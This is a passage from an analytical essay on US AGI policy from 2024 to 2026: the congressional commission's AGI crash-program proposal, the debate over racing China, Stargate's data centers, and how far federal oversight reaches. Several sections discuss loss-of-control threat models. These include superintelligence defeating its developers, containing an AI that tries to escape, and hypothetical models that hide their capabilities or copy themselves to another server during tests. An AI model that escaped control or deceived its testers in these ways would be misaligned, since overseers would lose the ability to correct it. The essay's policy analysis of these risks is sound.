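Two commissioners' backgrounds make them plausible champions of the proposal. Jacob Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a data analysis company with large military contracts, and he defended the recommendation in the press when it came out. Michael Kuiken had spent two decades on congressional staffs, including as the senior national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, who appointed him to the commission. Schumer also led the Senate working group whose May 2024 roadmap had asked committees to define AGI and assess its risks, so Kuiken would have known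 that discussion well. But the executive summary does not name a drafter, so any account of who first suggested the program is a guess.

In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, a podcast about the following year's report, Kuiken and fellow commissioner Leland Miller described how the commission works. Miller said the commissioners drive the agenda and the staff do the research, and that staff often tell a commissioner that the evidence does not support a claim. Kuiken contrasted the commission with congressional offices, which spend their days on "the alligators closest to the boat". He said the commissioners are supposed to look further ahead and raise issues that are not yet in the headlines.

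Kuiken's description is probably the best defense of the AGI proposal, since a commission looking for threats several years away can't expect much proof. The commission also has a record of ideas that seemed early but later made progress. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill against dependence on certain Chinese biotechnology companies, came from the commission. But if the staff check claims as strictly as Miller described, it is odd that the commission's top recommendation came with so little evidence.

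### The evidence about China

Helberg made the commissioners' case to Reuters on the day of publication. He argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change have often shifted the global balance of power, and said "China is racing towards AGI". He also said electricity was a bottleneck for training large models and suggested faster permits for data centers as one way for government and business to work together.

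His first claim, about history, is hard to dispute in its general form. Britain's early lead in steam power is an obvious example. The claim about China is much more specific, and the need to race depends on it. If China was not trying to build AGI, the United States could lead without a crash program and would have time to work on safety.

On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched it for evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. By his count, its 793 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, all in the passages recommending the American program. The technology chapter describes China's wish to lead in AI and to protect its industry from American restrictions. The introduction to USCC's executive summary lists AI with semiconductors, aviation, batteries and robotics as industries that China wants to dominate. A country can want a large AI industry without trying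 to build AGI.

Lovely also looked at what Chinese officials had published. The State Council's 2017 plan aims for world-leading AI by 2030, a goal American politicians often quote. Its target for the core industry was 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely converted to about $190 billion in current dollars. A commercial forecast put the Chinese AI market in 2030 at about $155 billion and the American one at $224 billion. The plan therefore looks like ambitious industrial policy, because someone who expected AGI by 2030 would presumably expect it to be worth vastly more. The plan also calls for AI laws and ethical norms. In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party published a document that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called the clearest sign yet that worries about AI safety had reached the top leadership.

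He compared the commission's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. The warnings helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and helped justify a big military buildup. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

Some of these criticisms have decent replies. A plan from 2017 is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in late 2024, because ChatGPT had changed almost everyone's view of AI in between. A government that had secretly decided to race would also be unlikely to publish the decision. The commissioners could also have cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose founder had openly named AGI as his aim. On November 20, the day after the report came out, DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model that seemed fairly close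 to OpenAI's best public one. Together, these are good evidence that a Chinese company was trying to build AGI and was not far behind. They are much weaker evidence of a state program, since OpenAI had the same goal and nobody took this to mean that the US government had joined the race.

Lovely also listed factual errors in the report. It referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. These errors are embarrassing in a report recommending a national AI program, and they suggest that few AI researchers had read the draft. They have little bearing on whether AGI is near or whether China wants it.

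The evidence that China was racing toward AGI was weak at the time, although Lovely did not claim to have shown that there was no race. This weakness is serious because the recommendation could itself prompt China to race. A Chinese official unsure about American intentions would learn from it that a bipartisan commission had unanimously approved a call for a race. If that official then argued for a Chinese crash program, Helberg's claim would become true partly because the commissioners had acted on it.

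### Loss of control and the logic of a race

The recommendation does not mention safety tests, alignment or human control of the system. Lovely's count implies that the full report has no separate discussion of the dangers of AGI under that name. He also pointed out that the commissioners were calling for superintelligent AI with no plan for controlling it.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, replied within days that "an AGI race is a suicide race". Starting from the commission's own definition, he argued that a system that surpasses the best people at every task also surpasses the best AI researchers, so it could improve and copy itself very quickly. He said no one knows how to predict or control such a system, and nobody would have time to learn how during a race, when everyone would be tempted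 to hand more decisions to the AI to keep up. The winner would therefore have a system that nobody could control. Tegmark wanted the United States to build powerful but limited "tool AI" for science, industry and defense instead.

He also accused the commissioners of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI would almost certainly be controllable. That seems unfair to the recommendation itself, which makes no claim about whether AGI could be controlled. The commissioners wrote about "acquiring" AGI as if it were military hardware, and they don't seem to have discussed control.

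People who favor a race usually reply to Tegmark that American restraint would not save anyone if Chinese developers built an uncontrollable system anyway. Tegmark thinks Chinese leaders don't want to lose control any more than American leaders do, so both governments have a selfish reason to restrain their own companies. This is plausible, given how much China's leaders value control, but both governments would have to believe in the danger, and in 2024 most officials in Washington had given little sign that they did.

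Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman tried to make the argument more exact in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from the winter of 2024–25. They grant the advocates of a race two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give whoever gets it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational and understand this. Without these assumptions, there would be little reason for a crash program. Katzke and Futerman argue that both also make the race extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

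- **War.** If China's leaders believe that the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, they have a strong reason to attack before it does.
- **Loss of control.** A system strong enough to defeat a rival's military is also strong enough to defeat its own developers if it has the wrong goals, and developers in a hurry will do less to find out.
- **The end of democratic checks.** The few people who command the system would have more power than any court, legislature or electorate could restrain.

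They conclude that the two countries face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Some invented numbers make the idea clearer. Suppose that American leaders rate the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. For the United States, holding back is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If American leaders thought a two-sided race was nearly as bad as holding back alone, and valued it at 1.2 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to one sixth. The more dangerous the race is, the less they need to trust China to justify holding back.

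The conclusion depends on the 3 in the lower left corner. Someone who expects to get superintelligence without a war, and to control it, would put 5 there, because winning alone would be better than nobody having it. Racing would then be worth 2 + 3*p*, which is higher than 1 + 3*p* whatever China does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly how Aschenbrenner sees the situation, although he worries about control. Tegmark would put something close to zero in that corner. The disagreement about racing is therefore largely a disagreement about alignment, which the commissioners left out.

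The value of *p* matters too. Each side would want to check that the other had stopped. Aschenbrenner doubted that any agreement would hold, but Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification. Large training runs need large data centers, which are hard to hide, so I expect inspection to work better against a huge project than against a small team with a clever algorithm.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related objection to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 AI commission, and Wang was then the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Schmidt and Wang objected even though both wanted the United States to stay ahead.

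Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that the plan depends on rivals doing nothing. A crash program would need an enormous computing complex, which satellites could see. China's leaders would conclude that the United States was about to gain permanent control over them, or was about to lose control of a superintelligence that would kill everyone. Either way, they would have good reason to interfere. They could start with spying, go on to cyberattacks that quietly corrupt training runs, and finally bomb the data centers or the power stations that serve them. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They want the United States to rely on the threat of sabotage to deter any country from seeking dominance, while keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and building up its own chip industry.

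The theory's weak point is that sabotage requires good information. A missile launch is easy to see, but a rival might not notice when a new algorithm makes existing computers ten times as useful. A government unsure of its rival's progress might attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. Still, the objection to the commission's plan relies on only one part of the theory, the claim that China would react to an openly declared American race, and that is very likely.

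### Security as the reason for a government project

Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risks, made the best argument for giving the government a large role. Its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, were much more worried about the dangers than the commissioners were. They talked to more than 100 specialists, including people from special forces, intelligence agencies and AI labs, before the company published *America's Superintelligence Project* in April 2025.

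They reported that the country's AI data centers were easy to spy on and sabotage. By one estimate in the report, an attack costing around $20,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for six months or more. Many replacement parts came from China, which could delay shipments. Security at the AI labs was also poor, and some employees assumed that China already had whatever it wanted.

A company can hire guards and encrypt its files, but it can't run a counterintelligence service, give its staff government security clearances or threaten to retaliate against a foreign state. The Harrises therefore argued that if someone is going to build superintelligence, only a state-backed project could protect the work. Critics of a national project often overlook that leaving AGI to private companies is also dangerous if China can steal each breakthrough soon after it happens, because the companies would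 then be advancing China's work as well as their own.

The Harrises attached conditions that make their project quite different from the commission's. The builders would have to replace vulnerable Chinese parts and design new sites for security from the start, because security is very hard to add later. They would need to vet the researchers, which is awkward because many of the best are foreign citizens. They would also have to contain the AI itself, in case it tried to escape. Finally, the project would need checks on the officials in charge, so that a small group could not use the system to seize power.

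These conditions cover theft, sabotage, loss of control and abuse of power. The commissioners addressed none of them in their recommendation, which concentrates on getting companies money and parts. A program that followed it would probably have made the security problem worse at first, because it would have made the contents of the data centers more valuable before anyone had secured them.

It is less clear that a government project could meet the conditions and still win a race, because vetting and secure construction are slow. Secrecy would protect the model weights, but it would also limit the outside criticism that helps researchers find mistakes in their alignment methods. Few people outside the Manhattan Project could check its physics, but the physicists were able to test a bomb and survive the test. If a project can find out whether its superintelligence is aligned only by switching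 it on, it may then be too late to correct a mistake.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would add that a single fortified complex gives a rival an obvious target. The Harrises could reply that companies were building huge data centers anyway, so there would be targets even without a national project, and that soldiers could at least defend the project's complex. I find the security argument fairly convincing as a case for government protection of the labs, but weaker as a case for a race, since a well-guarded project could also go slowly.

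### What happened to the recommendation

If a member of Congress wrote a bill to create the program, it attracted little notice, as is common for the commission's proposals. A bill would have had to settle questions the commissioners left open, starting with the cost. Kuiken told ChinaTalk, when discussing a different set of proposals, that all of them required money.

A year later, the AGI program was no longer among the 28 recommendations in USCC's public list, *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025). The items closest to AI are about hardware. The commissioners asked Congress to require tracking technology for advanced chips, and to let customers in China rent the best ones through the cloud instead of buying them. They also asked for a task force on robots and other autonomous systems, under the president's national security adviser.

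The commissioners may not have dropped the idea. Item 8 of the list is a single sentence that refers readers to a classified annex for a recommendation on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition". Readers without a security clearance cannot tell whether the annex recommends an AGI program or covers something else, such as chips or spying.

The 2025 commissioners asked for another national technology goal, "Quantum First" by 2030. Like the AGI proposal, it combines a race with China, a call for significant funding and a claim that the first country to succeed might gain a lasting advantage. But it is better drafted, because it sets a date and names three fields in which American quantum computers should outperform ordinary ones: cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. The commissioners were also more open about their evidence. They wrote that they were presuming, for the purposes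 of the recommendation, that China was racing to build quantum computers that could break codes and was probably hiding its best work. A similar statement in the 2024 AGI proposal would have answered some of Lovely's criticism.

In its 2025 list, the commission recommended that the Pentagon set up a factory for drones and other unmanned vehicles. The government would own it and a contractor would operate it, much as companies ran the Manhattan Project's plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. For AGI, the commission had recommended only contracts and priority ratings.

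By March 2026 the commission's staff were describing Chinese AI in a way that fits badly with the idea of a race whose only goal is AGI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper on China's open AI models, still uses the 2024 definition of AGI in its glossary, but its argument is about manufacturing. It argues that because openly available models need less computing power to use well, Chinese manufacturers can deploy them widely and collect industrial data that nobody else has. Even successful limits on China's training chips might not stop it from gaining an advantage this way. If this is right, an American lead in AGI would not settle an important part of the competition, unless AGI were so powerful that factory data no longer mattered.

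The commission published its next report on November 18, 2026. The landing page for USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists Randall Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. Both were among the 12 who approved the 2024 report, which contained the original proposal. One of the new report's ten chapters covers China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights.

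The new report has 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as key. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, describes three that bear on AI:

- Congress should require independent security reviews and time-limited permits before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models for certain purposes, such as critical infrastructure or work with sensitive personal data.
- Companies that export advanced AI chips to China should have to certify that the sales do not take manufacturing capacity the United States needs.
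- The government should start an "American data initiative" to manage federal data and give people more control over their personal information.

The summary does not mention an AGI program. It covers only some of the 30 recommendations, so this is weaker evidence than the 2025 list, although a reporter writing about AI and chips would probably have mentioned a second call for a Manhattan Project. The three proposals the summary describes deal with data security, supply and misuse, and none concerns an AI system that its own developers cannot control.

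Congress was by then getting very different proposals. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, published the same day as the commission's report, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the Democratic majorities elected that month to push for bills on data centers, frontier model safety and workers' welfare. Ideas with some support in both parties ranged from mandatory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence.

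## January 2025: Stargate, a private buildout with presidential backing

Two months after the commission proposed an AGI program without stating its cost, a group of companies announced a private plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centers for OpenAI to use.

### The announcement

President Trump appeared at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, with Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The three executives were forming a company called Stargate. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) called it "the largest AI infrastructure project by far in history" and predicted it would create more than 100,000 jobs "almost immediately".

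Son promised to start spending $100 billion immediately and to aim for $500 billion within Trump's term. By his account, he had promised Trump $100 billion in December, Trump had told him to go for $200 billion, and he had now come back with $500 billion. A few minutes later, Trump counted the December pledge separately from the $500 billion. The number looks more like an ambition than a sum of signed contracts, and OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) says only that the new company "intends to invest" it.

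The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Microsoft and the chip designers Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners. OpenAI would be the only user of the sites, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project*.

Work had already begun in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle was leasing a campus from the developer Crusoe. Ellison said ten buildings of half a million square feet each were going up there. Son told Trump that the partners "wouldn't have decided unless you won". That may be true of the $500 billion, but it can't be true of Abilene, because Crusoe had applied for a permit to build a gas power plant there before the election, five months ahead of the announcement, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers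 Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

Trump offered the companies help with electricity and permits, but no money. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before, and he promised further "emergency declarations" so that they could build power plants next to their data centers.

### Two descriptions of the same project

Stargate's partners described its connection to AGI in different ways. Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was not the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow. Altman said he was pleased "for AGI to get built here". OpenAI wrote that the partners looked forward to developing AI, "and in particular AGI", for the benefit of humanity.

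Trump did not use the term. He made Stargate sound like a very large construction project with possible medical benefits. He talked about jobs, big buildings and electricity, and asked Altman to say something about medicine. Ellison then described a personal cancer vaccine that a robot could make in about 48 hours.

OpenAI also made a stronger claim about national security than Trump did. It called Stargate "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies", but did not explain how. It announced no military customer or secure facility, and did not promise that the government could use the computers. Trump described the race mostly as a competition for investment. "China is a competitor, and others are competitors," he said, and he claimed that the money would normally have gone to China. This was much milder than the commission's race to acquire AGI itself.

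Nobody at the event mentioned losing control of AI, including the two men who expected AGI soon. The reporters mostly asked about pardons, tariffs and Ukraine. The one question about data centers was whether Trump would rescind President Biden's week-old order opening federal land to them, and Trump said he would not.

### Federal land, with and without conditions

Biden had signed that order, Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14. He told the Defense and Energy departments each to find, if possible, at least three sites for "frontier AI data centers", which he defined as centers able to produce a model that roughly matches or beats the best of its time. The departments were to choose companies by June 30, 2025. The companies would aim to start construction by January 2026 and run at full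 capacity by the end of 2027.

The companies would own what they built and pay for everything, including rent at market value and the government's own environmental reviews. In return for the land, they would also accept conditions:

- They would follow federal standards for physical and computer security, which explicitly covered model weights.
- They would sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations of models that anyone developed or ran at the site.
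- They would disclose their investors, and keep out any that the two departments considered a security risk.
- They would offer the government access to the models for national security work, on terms at least as good as the market's.
- They would match the data center's electricity use, hour by hour, with new clean power.

The lease terms were more demanding than the voluntary tests in Biden's October 2024 memorandum, because a company that wanted the land had to let the institute evaluate its models. But they applied only on federal land, so they would not have bound Oracle and OpenAI at Abilene. The evaluations also had no pass mark. Biden did not say what would happen if the institute found that a model deceived its developers, and nothing in the terms required the company to stop.

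Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, six months after saying he wouldn't. He replaced it with order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which still opened federal land, the idea he had liked, but dropped the conditions. AI data centers that needed more than 100 megawatts of new power could qualify for faster environmental reviews, whether or not they were on federal land. The Interior and Energy departments were to offer sites, the Pentagon to lease land on military bases, and the Environmental Protection Agency to look for polluted industrial land that developers could reuse. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, also has a chapter on the subject.

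The two announcements and the two orders compare as follows on the four questions:

| | OpenAI's announcement | Trump's remarks | Biden's order | Trump's July order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI as a goal** | Yes | No | No; "frontier AI" | No |
| **Who builds and runs it** | Companies | Companies | Companies, on leased federal land | Companies |
| **Race** | "American leadership" | China as "a competitor" | Unnamed competitors "racing to take the lead" | Moving "further into the lead" |
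| **Loss of control** | Nothing | Nothing | Evaluations for "other significant risks", with no power to halt | Nothing |

### Did federal money go into Stargate?

The best-documented case of federal help is at the old Portsmouth plant in Pike County, Ohio. The plant once enriched uranium, as Oak Ridge did for the Manhattan Project. In 2025 the Energy Department included it among 16 of its properties listed as possible data center sites, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). In March 2026 the department announced that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would develop a 10-gigawatt data center there with its own power supply, mostly from gas. (A gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes.) Energy Secretary Chris Wright said it would help ensure that the country "wins the AI race".

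OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on the campus that August. Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio* describes the site as a mix of private and federal land, which SB Energy is developing with the Energy and Commerce departments.

Most of the money for the gas plant, $33.3 billion, comes from Japan under a trade and investment agreement that Trump made with the country in 2025. The federal government found the land and steered foreign capital to the project, but the known financing does not include a federal appropriation. Nor does the known financing of the original Stargate company, whose four shareholders were all investors from outside the US government.

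This could change, because in the July 2025 order Trump told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support data centers financially, which might include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy their output. The order also tells agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not bring the project under substantial federal control, which can spare it an environmental review. None of the Stargate deals announced by November 2026 included a grant or loan from that initiative.

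Local government would give up more. Under a draft agreement that Pike County (2026) published for public comment on November 18, the company would pay no property tax on each data center building for 15 years. It would instead pay local schools and other bodies $1.5 billion, provided it builds all 17 buildings. The parties had not yet signed a final agreement.

### What the companies had built by late 2026

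By the summer of 2025 the partners were measuring Stargate in gigawatts as well as dollars. That July, Oracle agreed to develop another 4.5 gigawatts for OpenAI. In *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle*, OpenAI described the White House commitment as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts and said that more than 5 gigawatts were "under development", which could mean anything from a signed contract to a building with servers installed.

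In September 2025 the partners announced more sites in Shackelford and Milam counties, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; Lordstown, Ohio; and a Midwestern location later identified as Wisconsin, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. That month the first two buildings at Abilene went into service, with about 200 megawatts between them, as LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter* reported.

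The French article also puts the total power of the servers running OpenAI's services, most of them in other companies' data centers, at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. When OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had reached its 10-gigawatt goal years early, most of that capacity must therefore have existed only in contracts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, OpenAI had contracted 3 of the 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including 2 from Amazon, which was not one of the original partners.

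Two later sources describe progress at the new sites. Epoch AI's data center directory covers Doña Ana County in its entry *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, and Thomas (2026) covers Shackelford County in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

| Site | Latest known stage | Power or chips |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Partly operating; six more buildings due in 2026 | 200 megawatts running by March 2026; about 1.2 gigawatts when complete |
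| Shackelford County, Texas | Under construction in October 2026 | State permit in November 2026 for 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines on the site |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Under construction in September 2026 | Chips equal to 5.1 million Nvidia H100s projected for late 2028 |
| Wisconsin | Reportedly under construction by March 2026 | |
| Pike County, Ohio | Leased in August 2026, with construction planned until 2032 | First 800 megawatts due in 2028 |

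More than a year after the announcement, the confirmed capacity at Abilene was 200 megawatts, or 2% of the 10-gigawatt goal. The project was further along than that percentage suggests, because a large campus takes years to build and then adds capacity in big steps. The six remaining buildings would bring Abilene to 1,200 megawatts.

The partners also fell out over expanding Abilene from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts, which they had discussed since mid-2025. The talks collapsed in early 2026 over financing terms and OpenAI's changing forecasts of what it needed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. Winter weather had also damaged the liquid cooling and shut several buildings for days. Nvidia gave Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped it court Meta as a tenant for the extra space, reportedly to keep out a rival's chips.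 Sachin Katti, an OpenAI executive, said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere, which is compatible with Bloomberg's account. LeMagIT, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI and Oracle were leaving Abilene altogether, but this doesn't fit Bloomberg's account or OpenAI's reply.

In June 2026 Cleanview argued that Stargate's data centers were taking longer and costing more than those of OpenAI's competitors. The first reason it gave was the difficulty of getting power. A grid connection could take up to seven years in parts of Virginia. Delivery of the large gas turbines that utilities use could take just as long, so Crusoe bought smaller ones derived from jet engines. Texas regulators added to the uncertainty in the autumn of 2026, when they stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing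 all data center permits.

Stargate's financing depended more and more on Nvidia. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio and buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. The Wall Street Journal reported that if OpenAI walked away and SB Energy had to sell the site, Nvidia would cover a loss of up to $105 billion. Nvidia was in effect lending OpenAI its credit so that OpenAI could fill the campus with Nvidia chips. OpenAI needed that credit because its 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, and Stargate's planned $500 billion was 38 times that. A sharp fall in demand for AI would put SB Energy, as landlord, and Nvidia, as both guarantor and chip supplier, in trouble at the same time.

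### How large a national project could have been

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (July 2025), Berg and Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimate what a government crash program might achieve. They assume that the government starts the project, that it pools the private sector's AI computers, and that its spending reaches the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program at their peaks. They do not recommend the idea or predict that it will happen.

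Their calculation begins with money. The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo's 0.8% would be $244 billion. They take the Apollo figure, spend it every year for three years, and set aside 20% for things other than hardware. They assume that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, so the three years of spending buy as much as

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $779 billion

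would at the first year's prices. An H100, the Nvidia chip they use as a yardstick, provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar. The whole purchase could therefore perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. If it ran for 100 days at 40% of its theoretical speed, and used a less precise number format that doubles the rate, it would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

A second estimate, based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, is 27 million H100-equivalents and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho's main estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and two years ahead of the trend.

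They estimate that the cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. This is probably their least reliable number, because it depends on chips becoming 40% more efficient every year and on the assumption about how heavily the chips are used. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, so 27 million H100s would need about 34 gigawatts.

Stargate's plan compares well with the national project. Spread evenly, $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year. As a share of the economy, that is almost exactly the Manhattan Project's peak and about half of Apollo's. The planned 10 gigawatts are more than Berg and Ho's cluster needs, but they are spread over many sites, and OpenAI originally had until 2029 to reach them. A single large site is the fairest comparison. If the New Mexico site has 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, it will have about a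 fifth of the national project's chips. On Berg and Ho's second estimate, that many chips could perform about 6 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, nearly 3,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. One private site might therefore come within a factor of four of the crash program's compute, about a year later.

Companies often don't build what they planned, though. Berg and Ho assumed that Abilene would reach 3.4 gigawatts, but warned that the plans were unclear. Eight months later, the companies had settled for 1.2 gigawatts. Berg and Ho also see obstacles to a national project. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to act, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. And developers test a big training run with a series of smaller ones, which take time however much money the developers have.

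Stargate does not pool the country's AI computers. It leaves Google, Meta and Amazon with their own chips and their own reasons to move quickly. Berg and Ho estimate that putting those computers under one organization would make the largest project four to five times bigger and bring progress forward by about a year, even without extra power. Stargate would still satisfy an official who mainly wanted more American computing power, but not Aschenbrenner, because it provides the spending without the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety work.

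### Security rules and who could order a halt

After Trump revoked Biden's order, the federal land program no longer required tenants to protect their model weights from foreign spies. OpenAI still had its own reasons to protect its weights, but those reasons were not new, and the Harris brothers judged in *America's Superintelligence Project* that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab despite them.

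Divided ownership makes Stargate harder to secure. At the New Mexico site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In Ohio, SB Energy will own and operate the buildings, partly on government land, while Nvidia supplies the equipment and OpenAI provides the models. A spy needs only one of these four companies to be careless. Groves could order all his Manhattan Project contractors to follow the same rules, but no one at Stargate has that authority.

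None of the announced Stargate terms makes the next building or training run depend on a safety test, and the financial terms discourage stopping. OpenAI owes rent in Ohio for 20 years even if it decides that its newest model is too dangerous to train further, and Nvidia could lose billions if OpenAI leaves. The cancellation charges in the commission's proposed contracts would have had a similar effect.

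Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI is training a model in New Mexico, and its testers find signs that the model is hiding what it can do. OpenAI's managers could stop the run immediately. Oracle might be able to switch off the chips, but it would risk a lawsuit from its largest customer, and it would probably not know about the test result. The president could call Altman and ask him to stop, but would need legal authority to compel him, and neither the Stargate announcement nor the July 2025 order provides it. The emergency powers that Trump discussed in January 2025 were meant to speed up construction.

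By the end of 2026, Texas officials who issue air permits for gas engines were the only officials who had delayed part of the buildout. Rural Ohioans tried to get a constitutional ban on very large data centers onto the state ballot. AP described opponents of such projects as worried about the environment, money and the effects of AI on society. A state can slow construction for many reasons, but it has no obvious way to stop a dangerous model already running in a finished data center.

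Situational Awareness forecasts a government AGI project, and Stargate doesn't disprove that forecast. If the government did step in, much of the expensive computing infrastructure would already be in place.

### The case for private ownership

The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* responds to Aschenbrenner on this point. It treats his forecasts about spending, AGI and military competition as plausible, but argues that a state takeover does not follow from them. Electricity, aerospace and the Internet also became essential to armed forces, but private companies still own most of those industries.

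A reader of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* replied that none of those industries had a choke point. Nuclear weapons do, because enriching uranium is hard and fairly easy to monitor, and a giant training cluster is similar. This reply shows that a government could take control of AGI more easily than it could have taken control of electricity, and perhaps that it would want to, but not that it should.

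One argument for leaving AGI to companies is that investors pay for the mistakes. When OpenAI's forecasts changed, it dropped the Abilene expansion and looked for space elsewhere. That would have been much harder in a federal program with multiyear contracts, priority ratings and a Texas senator protecting the project. The argument is weaker for Ohio, where the county may forgo 15 years of property tax, but SoftBank, Nvidia and their lenders would still bear most of the loss if the project there failed.

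Private ownership also separates the developer from the inspector. If the Pentagon owned the leading AGI project, the officials judging its safety would work for the same president who wanted it finished. A company is easier to inspect, sue, fine or shut down than a government project, and its rivals have a reason to point out its failures. Having several owners also makes it less likely that a handful of officials will control a superintelligence alone, which was one of Katzke and Futerman's main fears.

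This second argument is the strongest for private ownership, but it depends on having an inspector. Biden's lease terms would have been a modest start, with companies owning the data centers and the AI Safety Institute evaluating the models inside them. Under the July 2025 order, a company can build on the same federal land without letting the government test its models.

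## January to July 2025: federal safety policy changes and the AI Action Plan appears

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and the day before he introduced Stargate, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed in 2023. The revocation ended AI companies' duty to report their safety tests to the government.

The administration defended revoking Biden's AI executive order in its July AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), writing that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is a fair word, because the order mostly required developers to submit reports. Commerce had proposed a detailed rule for those reports in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office. His advisers were therefore objecting mainly to regulation that a later administration might have based on the order.

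The revocation also removed the clause that made a model's ability to evade human control a reason for federal attention. After January 20, no federal rule required a company to tell the government if its model had, for example, copied itself to another server during a test.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He called for the United States to retain its dominance in AI and told agencies to find and undo anything they had done under Biden's order that hindered that goal. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

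The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), continued after the order ended. The testing agreements it had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 were voluntary, so they did not depend on the reporting requirement.

### Vice President Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". Britain held the first summit in the series in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit.

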